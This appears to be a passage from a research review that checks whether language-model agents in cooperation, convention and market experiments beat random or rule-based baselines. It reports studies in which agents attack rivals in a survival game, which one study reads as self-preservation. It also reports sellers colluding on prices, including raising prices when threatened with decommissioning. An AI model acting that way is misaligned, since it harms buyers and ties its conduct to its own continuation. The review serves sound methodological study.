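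A second approach keeps a familiar game but changes the payoffs. In the ultimatum game with 100 points, people often reject offers below about a third. Suppose the responder now receives 40 points for rejecting. An agent that repeats what it has read would still accept an offer of 35, while one that reasons from the payoffs would reject it to get 40. Both would reject 20 and accept 45, so only offers between about 33 and 40 can distinguish them. Bin Tareaf ran a version of this test, and only one model in twelve moved its threshold to match the new payoffs. But an agent that fails the test isn't necessarily repeating what it has read, since it may accept every offer or ignore the payoffs.

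Researchers can also choose the text a model is trained on. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several other models with historical cutoffs, some as early as 1875. Yakura and colleagues point out that telling a modern model to forget everything after 1930 is no substitute, because later knowledge still leaks into its answers.

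If a group of Talkie agents formed a convention, they couldn't have learned to do so from experiments on naming games, which all came decades after Talkie's training cutoff. If they failed, the reason might be that Talkie is a weak model. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that Talkie's conversational version appears to struggle even with fill-in-the-blank questions. An ideal comparison would use two models with identical training except for the relevant papers, but Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a historical model only in its cutoff.

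### People read social science too

Barrie and Törnberg concede that data leakage has a human form, and cite a 1991 study as finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games. The sociologist Anthony Giddens regarded it as a basic condition of social science that its ideas can change the behavior they describe. If knowing a theory disqualified a participant, many experiments on university students would also be open to question.

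But an experimenter can recruit people who haven't studied economics, and even economics students have read different things. Twenty-four copies of one model were all trained on the same text. If one student in a class of 24 knows how such games usually end, the other 23 still have to find out by playing, whereas all 24 copies may start with that information.

How much this matters depends on whether the claim is about people or about the agents. A simulation whose agents repeat published findings can't provide new evidence about human behavior. But if companies deploy such agents, a convention the agents form from memory is as real as any other. *The PIMMUR Principles* therefore exempts studies of how machine groups behave in their own right. Recall still matters in those studies, because agents that coordinate only by remembering a famous game may fail to coordinate in a situation that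 nobody has described.

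## Cooperation and conventions compared with rule-based learners

Studies of cooperation among language models usually compare models with each other or with people. Bin Tareaf also ran simple rule-based agents in the same games for the SILICA benchmark (August 2026).

SILICA covers a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, bargaining games, the naming game, and the game in which players request money and earn a bonus for undercutting each other by one. Twelve open-weight models played 9,115 runs, and the rule-based agents played another 150.

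### Two short rules

In the public goods game, four agents each receive 20 points per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every agent 0.4 points, so a one-point contribution earns the group 1.6 points but leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off. People typically contribute about half of their points at first and around 15 percent by the end.

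The conditional cooperator is a rule that economists drew from experiments on people in this kind of game. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Contribute about half in the first round.
2. After each round, look at what the others contributed on average.
3. Contribute slightly less than that in the next round.

Bin Tareaf's conditional cooperators gave 48 percent of their points in the first round and 7 percent in the last. Agents that always gave 81 percent of the previous round's average would produce about the same decline without ever deciding to stop cooperating.

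The Roth–Erev learner, which Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed in 1995, does not use other agents' actions as input. It keeps a weight for each action, chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights, and adds whatever it earns to the weight of the action it just took. In SILICA's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one agent defects, it earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

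Suppose both weights start at 10. A learner that earns 5 points by defecting then has a weight of 10 for cooperating and 15 for defecting, so it will cooperate next time with a probability of 40 percent. If both players had cooperated, that probability would have risen to 57 percent. Across the four possible results of a first round between two such learners, the average probability of cooperating falls from 50 to 48.5 percent.

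### Cooperation in SILICA

Bin Tareaf plots three classical baselines for the public goods game but discusses only these two. The article's text does not describe a purely random agent, so the last column below is calculated.

| Measure | People | Language models | Rule-based agents | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 20–50% | No model in this range | Roth–Erev learner: 42% | 50% |
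| Public goods contribution, round 1 | About 50% | 8 of 11 models match | Conditional cooperator: 48% | 50% |
| Public goods contribution, round 10 | About 15% | No model matches | Conditional cooperator: 7% | 50% |
| Interactions until a convention forms | A convention always forms | 50 for six models | Minimal naming game: 2,076 | No convention |

The language models' best result is matching human contributions in the first round of the public goods game, but an agent that contributes a random amount would also average 50 percent. The decline in human contributions is harder to reproduce. Of the eleven models, seven ended up contributing more than at the start, three ended where they began, and only Qwen3-32B declined. It fell from 15 percent to zero, which also differs from the human pattern.

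The conditional cooperator's success is not very surprising, because researchers designed the rule to describe how people play such games. The Roth–Erev learner was not designed that way, and its contributions fell by only three percentage points. The comparison still shows that contributions can decline without any planning, and that most of these language models don't follow even the simple rule that would cause the decline.

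In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Roth–Erev learner's cooperation rate falls within the human range, but this isn't difficult. A coin toss gives 50 percent cooperation, at the edge of the range, and a slow learner has little time to move away from that rate in ten rounds. Surprisingly, all twelve language models fall outside this wide range. Five cooperated in every round and Qwen3-4B never did, so fixed one-line rules reproduce half of the models exactly.

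These scores also can't show why the five models cooperated. An agent that cooperates first and then copies its partner would score 100 percent against another like it, and so would an agent that always cooperates. A researcher could distinguish these two strategies by pairing each model with a scripted agent that defects.

### The first name on the list

SILICA's naming game has 24 agents and ten names. Bin Tareaf counted a convention as soon as 95 percent of the last 50 interactions were matches. Six models met this condition at interaction 50, the earliest possible point. For the five with complete records, all of the first twenty interactions were matches on the first name in the list. Agents choosing names at random would do this once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

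Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the models were retrieving a convention rather than negotiating one. But every agent had seen the same names in the same order, and the software replaced any unreadable answer with the first name. Agents that always take the first name on the list would also have reached a convention at interaction 50. A comparison with the word-list agents of the minimal naming game couldn't reveal this, because those agents don't read names from a list they are shown.

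Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own random ordering of the names. Agents that chose only by position would now match about one time in ten and never agree. The five models still agreed, but needed between 75 and 129 interactions, and Gemma-2 went from 130 interactions to 250. They settled on the same name as before, so they must share a preference for that name wherever it appears in the list. An eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached agreement in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before.

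However, a shared preference alone may not explain the 95 percent match rate. If each agent chose the shared favorite name 80 percent of the time and never learned, only about 64 percent of interactions would match. Unless the preference was nearly absolute, the agents must have adjusted to one another, as Bin Tareaf now believes they did.

Even with shuffled lists, the models were between 2 and 28 times as fast as the minimal naming game. This comparison depends heavily on how one programs the baseline. In Ashery and colleagues' version, word-list agents were as fast as language models that agreed in about fifteen rounds, or at most a few hundred interactions for 24 agents. The difference may arise because two agents who name a word at the same time match less often than a listener recognizes a speaker's word.

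### Order effects and altered payoffs

The order of options also affected cooperation. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt, keeping the wording and payoffs the same, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points, from 85 to 27 percent, and Llama 3.1's fell by 40 points. Qwen3-14B behaved as if an action's position in the list alone determined 58 percent of its choices.

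Changes in presentation altered behavior significantly in only 8 of 71 comparisons, whereas changes in content, such as giving agents a selfish personality, did so in 56 of 111. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Rule-based agents read no prompt, so comparing language models with them can't show how sensitive the models are to their prompts. To test whether the order of options matters, researchers have to rerun the language models with the options in a different order.

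Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs so that the familiar behavior no longer earned the most points. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always earned more than defecting. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds. Defecting at the end makes sense in the ordinary game, because nobody can retaliate afterwards, but here it loses points. A Roth–Erev learner has no information about which round is last, and a random agent defects equally often in every round. Neither would produce this jump, so the model was probably repeating a textbook result.

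In another version, the naming game rewarded mismatches, and the agents still formed conventions. Bin Tareaf takes this as a sign that the finding is robust. The result also suggests that the agents were ignoring their payoffs, since agents choosing at random among ten names would have mismatched nine times in ten and earned more.

In the altered ultimatum game, a responder receives 40 points for rejecting an offer. At first, the same model made and answered the offers, and seven of nine models never faced an offer in the range where recall and payoffs lead to different answers. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points.

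R1-Distill, the only model with reasoning training, made the choice that earned more points 98 percent of the time. The median across models was 61 percent. Choosing at random would score 50 percent, and always rejecting would score at least 67 percent, because six of the nine offers were below the 40 points earned by rejecting. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 30 or less, roughly where people start rejecting in the ordinary game, but accepted 33 and 37.

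The finding that simple rules come closer to people than these models do is well documented for small models, but it hasn't been tested on the larger leading models, which may behave differently. All twelve models tested can run on one consumer graphics card. R1-Distill completed only part of the tests. The human figures come mostly from university students in rich Western countries, and because they are published summaries, they can't show whether the models match the variation between individual people. Bin Tareaf worked alone, without an independent analyst to check the code, but released the complete records.

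### A lake that five fixed rules can save

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) is one of the best-known tests of cooperation among language models. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of the same model fish in a shared lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

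Piatti and colleagues report that only the most powerful of fifteen models ever achieved sustainable cooperation. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource alive for all twelve months in 53 percent of runs. Their main comparisons don't include random or rule-based agents, but one can calculate how such agents would do:

| Agents | Months survived | Tons caught per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always catch 10 tons | 12 | 120 |
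| Start at 11 tons, then copy the group's average | 4 | 39 |
| Catch a random amount from 0 to 100 tons | 1, in over 99% of runs | About 20 |
| Catch a random amount up to a fifth of the stock | 12, in over 90% of runs | Roughly 80 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 on average | 66 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 1 | 20 |

If all five agents always catch 10 tons, they get the best possible result, because they take 50 tons in total and the remaining 50 grow back to 100. Following this rule requires no foresight or concern for others, although the programmer had to work out the number.

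Agents that copy one another do equally well if they start at 10 tons, but badly if they start at 11. Those that start at 11 take 55 tons a month, and the stock falls from 100 to 90, 70 and 30 before they empty the lake in the fourth month. They are just as willing to reciprocate as the agents that started at 10, but an arithmetic error of one ton reduces their catch by two thirds.

In GovSim, random agents that can request all the fish in the lake deplete it immediately, as did four of the language models. We can't tell from that score whether a model is greedy, confused or choosing at random. But if each random agent can take no more than an equal share of the current stock, together they catch half of it on average, which is exactly the sustainable amount, and they do better than GPT-4o. This limit improves their results much as the no-loss constraint improved those of Gode and Sunder's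 traders. It raises the same objection, because GovSim doesn't impose the limit and the agents would have to adopt it themselves.

Piatti and colleagues' own tests also suggest that the groups' survival depended on arithmetic. When they asked models to choose a catch without any group interaction, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time. Performance on that test accounted for 92 percent of the variance in how long the models' groups survived.

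Their most successful intervention, universalization, supplied the missing number. Named after the moral question "What if everybody does that?", it tells agents that stocks will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount, which is 10 tons for a full lake. The hint lengthened survival by four months on average, but this is weak evidence of moral reasoning because an agent could achieve a perfect score by copying the number from the prompt.

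The evidence on communication is better. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four most successful models, the agents overused the resource by 22 percent. Since the models and the lake stayed the same, the discussions must have made the difference, either by building trust or by spreading the correct catch size. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the discussions and the hint, so agents must work out a sustainable catch from the stock and past catches.

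A newer version of GovSim lets agents write and vote on laws, including laws that remove a member when the lake can't feed all five. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that such a law passed nearly seven times as often when it postponed the removal as when it named the victim. Agents that voted by coin toss would pass both kinds of law equally often, so the difference must come from how the models respond to the wording.

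### Generosity across generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied whether groups of agents become more generous over time. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, half the agents may donate some of their units to a partner, who receives double the amount given. Donors know how much their partner gave in the previous round and a little about the partner's earlier partners. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can benefit from giving only through reputation.

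Vallinder and Hughes had AI agents play a game over ten generations, and repeated the experiment five times with each of three models. After twelve rounds, the richest half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own, and played the next game with them. Vallinder and Hughes report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents evolved cooperation, while GPT-4o agents became less generous and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved little.

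Vallinder and Hughes report no results for random agents or agents with fixed rules. If everyone always gives the same share, the average holdings after one game are:

| Share that every donor gives | Average final units |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| 44% | 238 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 54% | 554 |
| Everything | 30,720 |

Agents that give a random share each time also end with 394 units on average, as do agents that start by giving 50 percent and then match the share their partner last gave. Because gains compound, raising donations from 44 to 54 percent more than doubles everyone's wealth. Large differences in final wealth between models may therefore come from small differences in generosity.

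Cooperation that rises from one generation to the next is a more demanding test. If each agent gives a fixed share regardless of reputation, the stingiest agents receive as much as everyone else and keep more of it, so they survive and donations decline. GPT-4o's donations declined in this way, and distrust isn't needed to explain it. Claude's donations rose, so something must have offset the advantage of being stingy.

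Reputation could explain the rise in donations, since stingy agents end up with less when others give less to ungenerous partners. But the new Claude agents may just have written down higher numbers than the ones they had read. In the best Claude run, donations rose by an average of 4.35 percent per generation. Newcomers make up half of each generation, so they would produce that increase by giving about 9 percent more than the survivors. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than survivors, and they say that ruling out this explanation would require testing newcomers against a fixed population.

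Another of their tests supports the reputation explanation. Cooperation among Claude agents increased less when donors could see only one step of history. Newcomers who simply raised the numbers would have no reason to respond to that limit. Both explanations may be partly right.

The agents' own strategies could provide a better baseline. One tenth-generation Claude agent decided to open with 62 percent, then give a weighted average of recent donations plus 19 percent, up to 89. If everyone followed this rule, donations would reach the maximum by the third round. The rule is already nearly a computer program, so a researcher could translate every strategy into code and replay the game without a language model. If the results stayed the same, the model would have contributed by writing the rules rather than applying them.

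Claude succeeded in the three runs whose first generation gave 50, 53 and 54 percent, and failed in the two that began at 44 and 47. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity. This is plausible, but with three successes in five runs, the three most generous groups would be the successful ones 1 time in 10 by chance.

When donors could also spend units to take units away from a partner, Claude agents became richer on average. They used this option in only 0.06 percent of encounters, so the punishments themselves are unlikely to explain the gain. The threat of punishment may have helped, or the five new runs may have gone better by chance. Gemini agents punished in 14 percent of encounters and became poorer. Bin Tareaf similarly found that the option to punish reduced final contributions in a public goods game for four of nine models, although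 it usually raises contributions among people.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that such experiments show models sustaining norms but not what the models treat as being at stake, because the experimenter sets the stakes. Vallinder and Hughes, for example, told every agent to maximize its units, but a purchasing agent told only to "get a good deal" has no such score to follow. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) keeps the self-interested agents, adds public gossip, and works out in theory when gossip should make cooperation worthwhile. This gives a benchmark of rational play, the opposite extreme from a random agent.

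### Baselines in other survival games

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), "baseline" means the default version of the simulation rather than a simpler agent. Agents use up energy by generating text and can earn more by answering questions. When the prompt told them to maximize the group's total energy instead of their own, they began donating energy to revive agents that had run out, sometimes sacrificing their own survival. Random agents would donate equally often under both instructions, so the change is a response to the prompt. However, it shows agents following an instruction more than cooperation emerging.

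Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, compared their agents' movements with a random walk but reported no such comparison for sharing or attacking. When two agents had 20 units of energy each and no source of food, GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, apparently five out of six. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as self-preservation.

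Agents could choose among eight actions: moving in one of four directions, staying, reproducing, sharing and attacking. An agent that chose at random for ten steps, about as long as 20 units last on the move, would have a 74 percent chance of attempting at least one attack. GPT-4o's attack rate is close to that, so the rate alone doesn't suggest that it wasn't choosing at random, although its written reasons for attacking do. Random choice can't easily explain why GPT-4.1 and both Claude models never attacked.

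Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, ran rule-based learners in a game about a shared resource. The agents tended to copy the strategies of richer agents and gave up some of their own payoff to punish anyone who harvested more than the group allowed. Cooperation faded when the researchers switched off punishment, as it does among people. They used this result to check that their simulation was realistic before adding language models.

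The rule-based agents are a less useful baseline for those models because several things changed at once. The language models read about other agents' results instead of copying strategies directly, and they judge for themselves whom to punish. They also vote on norms in ordinary language, whereas the rule-based agents adopt the median of the proposed limits. If the two kinds of society differ, the cause could be the model or any of these changes.

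*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) comes closer to a zero-intelligence comparison. In its sustainability game, agents produce goods, attack one another and may drive everyone to extinction. Rule-based agents play in the same environment. For each run, the program draws their tendencies to produce and attack at random, without tuning them to resemble language models. Many runs therefore show the range of outcomes that arbitrary rules can produce. An outcome outside this range would be better evidence of something specific to language models than a difference from any single rule. But all agents in a run share the same rule, so the range doesn't cover societies that mix aggressive and peaceful agents.

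## Market efficiency and price collusion compared with random traders

Random traders were almost perfectly efficient in Gode and Sunder's auctions, so efficient trading by a group of language models shows very little, though inefficient trading needs an explanation. Researchers usually judge high prices against perfect competition and monopoly, and rarely ask what sellers would earn by pricing at random.

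### Language models in Smith's auction

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) recreated Smith's double auction with the same 11 buyers and 11 sellers as in the earlier example. All traders in a market used the same model, and each model played ten markets of five rounds. In each round, which lasted up to 300 turns, the program repeatedly picked an agent that hadn't traded yet, showed it the history of offers, and let it improve on the best offer so far. The prompt told agents never to trade at a loss, but the software didn't enforce this, so the agents were partly responsible for avoiding losses.

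| Traders | Efficiency in the worst and best rounds | Trades per round | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36–67% | 2.2–3.8 | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58–83% | 3.3–5.4 | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79–91% | 5.5–6.2 | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| Smith's students | Not given | 5–7 | 11.8 | 3.5 |

The price spread is the typical distance of prices from the equilibrium price of 2.00, as a percentage of 2.00.

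Most offers improved on the previous one by one cent. This keeps as much profit as possible if the offer succeeds, but it uses up turns. If the best bid and the best ask are a dollar apart and each turn narrows the gap by a cent, a trade takes about 100 turns. A round then has room for three trades, half the efficient number. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap had almost closed, and they made about three trades per round. Gemini agents accepted gaps of around 50 cents and traded more often.

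The three most valuable trades in this market produce 80 percent of the possible gains, yet GPT-5.4 reached only 56 percent in a round that averaged 3.0 trades. Too few trades can't fully explain that shortfall, so some of the wrong agents must have been trading.

A random trader can reach a deal much sooner than one that changes its price a cent at a time. If the best bid is 1.50, a random seller with a cost of 1.00 who may ask up to 4.00 has a one in six chance each turn of asking 1.50 or less, so it sells after about six turns on average. A seller who starts at 2.50 and drops a cent per turn needs 100. Random traders would probably beat GPT-5.4 here, but Struski and colleagues didn't run any. The 99 percent efficiency from 1993 is only a rough guide, because those markets had 12 traders, different supply and demand schedules, software that blocked losses, and a limit of 30 seconds instead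 of 300 turns. Struski and colleagues have released their code, so someone could test this by adding a random strategy, which takes one line.

GPT-5.4 mini's price spread fell by more than half over the five rounds, which random traders can't achieve. The other two models showed no steady improvement. An average price near 2.00 wouldn't distinguish a model from random traders, because supply and demand are mirror images in this market and random offers over a symmetric range also average 2.00. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024) reports this pattern in an earlier rerun of Smith's experiment, where prices fluctuated around 2.00 and never settled.

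### When traders get only one chance

Random traders do well partly because they can keep trying to trade. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, tested language models under five sets of trading rules, some of which allow only one attempt. Under every set of rules, four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85, and the instructions about payoffs were the same.

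In bilateral bargaining, the program paired buyers and sellers at random, and each side named one price. The models realized 56.4 percent of the possible gains from trade. Chupilkin ran no simpler agents, but one can calculate their expected efficiency. If buyers bid at random between zero and their value, and sellers ask at random between their cost and 100, it is only 18 percent, because each pair has one chance to agree and most fail. If everyone names their true value or cost, it is 84 percent, the most that random pairing allows.

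The models did far better than random traders but far worse than a simple rule of making honest offers. That rule would be perfectly efficient in a call market, where the software collects all offers and then matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. The models averaged 88.6 percent efficiency in that market.

The ranking of the models also changed with the market rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 100 percent efficiency in the call market but 35.2 percent in the continuous double auction, where each agent got one turn per period. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 63.8 percent in the call market and 81.4 percent in the auction. A model's score in one type of market is therefore weak evidence of how well it trades.

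### Both kinds of trader in one market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) put language models and random traders in the same market. The random traders bought or sold arbitrary amounts each period, while the researchers controlled how the asset's true value changed over time. Prices were furthest from that value when all the traders were random, and the error fell steadily as Claude or Gemini agents replaced them.

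Price correction is a real difference between the models and random traders, but it is easy to achieve. The models that corrected prices best placed larger orders for a given gap between price and value, and a one-line program that buys in proportion to the gap would do the same. The random traders had no private values, so the experiment can't compare the two groups on allocative efficiency.

Market efficiency may not be the best measure for comparing AI agents with random traders. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) calls Gode and Sunder's result a direct and unresolved objection to building psychologically detailed trading agents. It adds that zero-intelligence models don't reproduce the extreme price moves and bursts of volatility seen in real markets, so detailed agents could still be useful for modeling these. Agents can also be compared with people. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets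 with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) found that when GPT-5.1 agents bought and sold expert services, prices were lower and business was concentrated among fewer sellers than when people did.

### What random sellers score on the collusion index

Studies of collusion often report a collusion index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

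The collusion measure is 0 when sellers earn what they would under ordinary competition and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist. A value of 0.67 does not necessarily mean that the sellers are two thirds of the way to a cartel.

The following example comes from none of the studies. Two firms have no costs, and buyers demand 1 − p units at price p, all from the cheaper firm. Competition would push the price and profit to zero. A monopolist would charge 1/2 and earn 1/4. Now let each firm draw its price at random between 0 and 1. The lower of two such prices equals m with density 2(1 − m), so expected industry profit is

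∫ m(1 − m) × 2(1 − m) dm = 1/6, with m running from 0 to 1

The index is (1/6)/(1/4), or 0.67, although neither firm responds to the other. If both draw prices from 0 to 1/2, expected profit is 1/8 and the index is 0.50. Adding random sellers lowers the index, as adding competitors would. With four sellers drawing from 0 to 1, it is 0.53, and with ten it is 0.30.

In other markets, random sellers score badly. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a market where buyers see the products as somewhat different and can also buy nothing. The competitive price is 1.47, the monopoly price is 1.92, and the prompt discourages prices above about 4.50. Most random prices between the cost of 1.00 and that ceiling would be too high to attract buyers, and by a rough calculation the index would be well below zero. Two sellers that always charge 1.80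 would score 0.90. An index near 1 in this market therefore rules out random pricing over the whole range, but not a fixed price that happens to be profitable.

### Q-learning and the failure to learn

The modern debate began with Q-learning programs, which are much simpler than language models. A Q-learning seller keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and then updates the estimate for the price it charged. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that two such programs learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it by cutting too, and then both returned to the high price. Economists regard this pattern as the mark of tacit collusion, which is collusion without an agreement.

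Others replied that high prices can also come from failed learning. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, showed that too little exploration can produce results that only look collusive. For example, in Lee's four-seller market, each seller earns 0.20 per period if all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, but a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold earns 0.34. Suppose each seller's program starts with a table of arbitrary profit estimates, 0.15 for charging 2.05 and 0.10 for charging 1.50. Every seller charges 2.05, earns 0.20, and raises its estimate for that price. If no seller ever tries 1.50, the collusion index is 1, but prices stay high only because the sellers haven't learned that a price cut would earn them more.

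Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the outcome depends on whether a program also learns from prices it didn't charge. In the example, a seller that worked out what 1.50 would have earned would undercut at once. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers with random starting values have a nonzero probability of getting stuck at high prices forever.

Even simpler rules can reach the highest allowed price. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired a language model with a rule that raises its price by a step after a sale and lowers it by a step after a period without one. In their market, the cheaper seller gets every customer, and sellers with equal prices split them. The model matched the rule's price from the third period on, so both kept selling and the rule kept raising its price. They reached the maximum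 in period 21.

Two copies of the rule can produce this result without a language model. If their starting prices are an even number of steps apart, they move toward each other, tie, and then rise together to the price ceiling, as a perfect cartel would. If their starting prices are an odd number of steps apart, they reach a stalemate in which they swap two neighboring prices forever.

Bichler and colleagues also ran seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible pairings. Of the 21 pairings without a program called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. When UCB, which favors prices it has tried less often, played against itself, prices stayed near the ceiling. One likely reason is that UCB makes few random choices, so two copies can change prices together and never discover undercutting.

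Those results describe the market after ten million periods. Programs that learned only from their own profits typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, while experiments with language models usually last between 30 and 300. That early, a standard learner is still trying prices across the whole range, so anyone who uses one as a baseline has to say how many periods it had run before the comparison.

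### Three studies of collusion among language models

Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, and wrote plans for its next turn. They used two prompts, for 21 runs each. Both prompts asked for long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The first stressed profit, and the second added that a lower price usually sells more.

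Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. The prompt that stressed profit led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Average profits with the prompt that mentioned lower prices imply an index of about 0.55. A repeat of the experiment in February 2026 used GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt, and its average profits imply an index of 0.43. The results were compared only with competition and monopoly.

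Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied whether two firms would divide a market between them. In each of 50 rounds, both firms chose how much to make of two products. One firm could make product A for 40 and B for 50, and the other had the reverse costs. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity. They measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a single seller. They also compared buyers' gains with those expected if the two firms competed.

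They report one GPT-4.1 run as textbook collusion. The other rows in this table are calculated from their demand and cost figures:

| Firms | Concentration | Buyers' gains, compared with competition |
|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Random quantities from 0 to 50 of each product | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Each firm makes 60 units of its cheaper product only | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 in the reported run | 1.00 | 0.73 |

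Lin and colleagues tested whether concentration was significantly above the competitive level, and whether buyers' gains differed from their competitive level. Random firms would pass both tests given enough rounds, and they would hurt buyers more than GPT-4.1 did. However, they would not leave a product entirely and stay out of its market.

Firms stayed out of the market for their costlier product, even though returning could have earned them about 200 more per round, on top of 1,800. Lin and colleagues infer that agents held back for fear of retaliation. But a firm that makes whatever is cheapest would also stay out, and according to the prompt, producing "a very low quantity - or even none" might be justified. Lin and colleagues also ran firms with equal costs, which is a better test because that rule then does not favor any product. They didn't force a firm to re-enter, which would have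 tested for retaliation directly.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had five sellers and five buyers trade for 30 rounds. Every seller had a cost of 80 dollars and every buyer a value of 100. In some sessions the sellers could message one another. In those sessions they asked for higher prices, and a language model that scored their written reasoning rated them as more coordinated. The average trade price was 90.52 dollars with messages and 87.71 without, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

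With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, supply equals demand at any price from 80 to 100 dollars. This makes the benchmark questionable, because Agrawal and colleagues call 90 dollars the competitive price only on the grounds that it is halfway between cost and value. Even the 96.26 dollars that sellers obtained when a message from the CEO threatened to decommission them is within the range.

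If all ten agents named random prices between 80 and 100 dollars each round, an average of 2.5 pairs would trade per round at an average price of 90 dollars, and the sellers together would earn 750 dollars over the session. The GPT-4.1 sellers earned less, averaging 451 dollars with messages and 613 without, and no condition in the study averaged more than 638. Dividing profits by the average margin suggests that about 43 trades took place with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150. If this was a cartel, it set prices so high that it lost trades.

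Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that a seller who lowers its ask by a cent may be signaling a wish to cooperate. Struski and colleagues warn against this reading because they saw the same one-cent steps in a market they hadn't set up to study collusion. They add that if language models don't reliably reach the competitive price, a price above it is weak evidence of collusion.

### Would they punish a price cut?

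If high prices alone don't identify collusion, researchers have to look at how sellers respond to each other. They can force one seller to cut its price for a single period and watch the others, hide rivals' past prices, or replace a rival with a different kind of seller.

| Seller | After a forced price cut | With rivals' past prices hidden | With a different rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices at random, or never changes its price | No response | No change | No change |
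| Stuck learner that sees only its own profits | Little or no response | No change | May slowly relearn |
| Copies its rival's last price | Matches the cut | Can't follow its rule | Takes on the rival's prices |
| Colludes by punishing | Cuts its price, then returns to the high one | Can't easily detect cheating | Keeps prices high only if the rival cooperates |

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners passed the price-cut test, but the evidence for language models is more indirect. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on its rival's price in the previous period. With the prompt that stressed profit, a 10-cent lower rival price was associated with a price about 1 cent lower in the next period. With the other prompt, the associated difference was 0.2 cents. Random sellers would show no such link, so the agents weren't pricing at random.

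A response this small would hardly deter a seller from cutting its price, though. In their market, two sellers at the monopoly price earn 33.8 each per period. A seller that cuts its price by 10 cents earns 38.0 if its rival does nothing. If the cut lasts, the estimates imply that the rival eventually lowers its own price by about 2 cents, and the undercutter still earns 37.1. The rival may respond more harshly to a large, sudden cut than to ordinary fluctuations, but only an experiment with forced cuts could establish that.

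The agents may expect a punishment that seldom comes. Fish and colleagues tested this by rewinding their runs and replacing an agent's written plan with a warning about price wars. The agent then raised its price by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Inserting a plan to undercut lowered prices by about as much. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The written plans clearly influence prices. Their effect in ordinary runs is less clear, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war.

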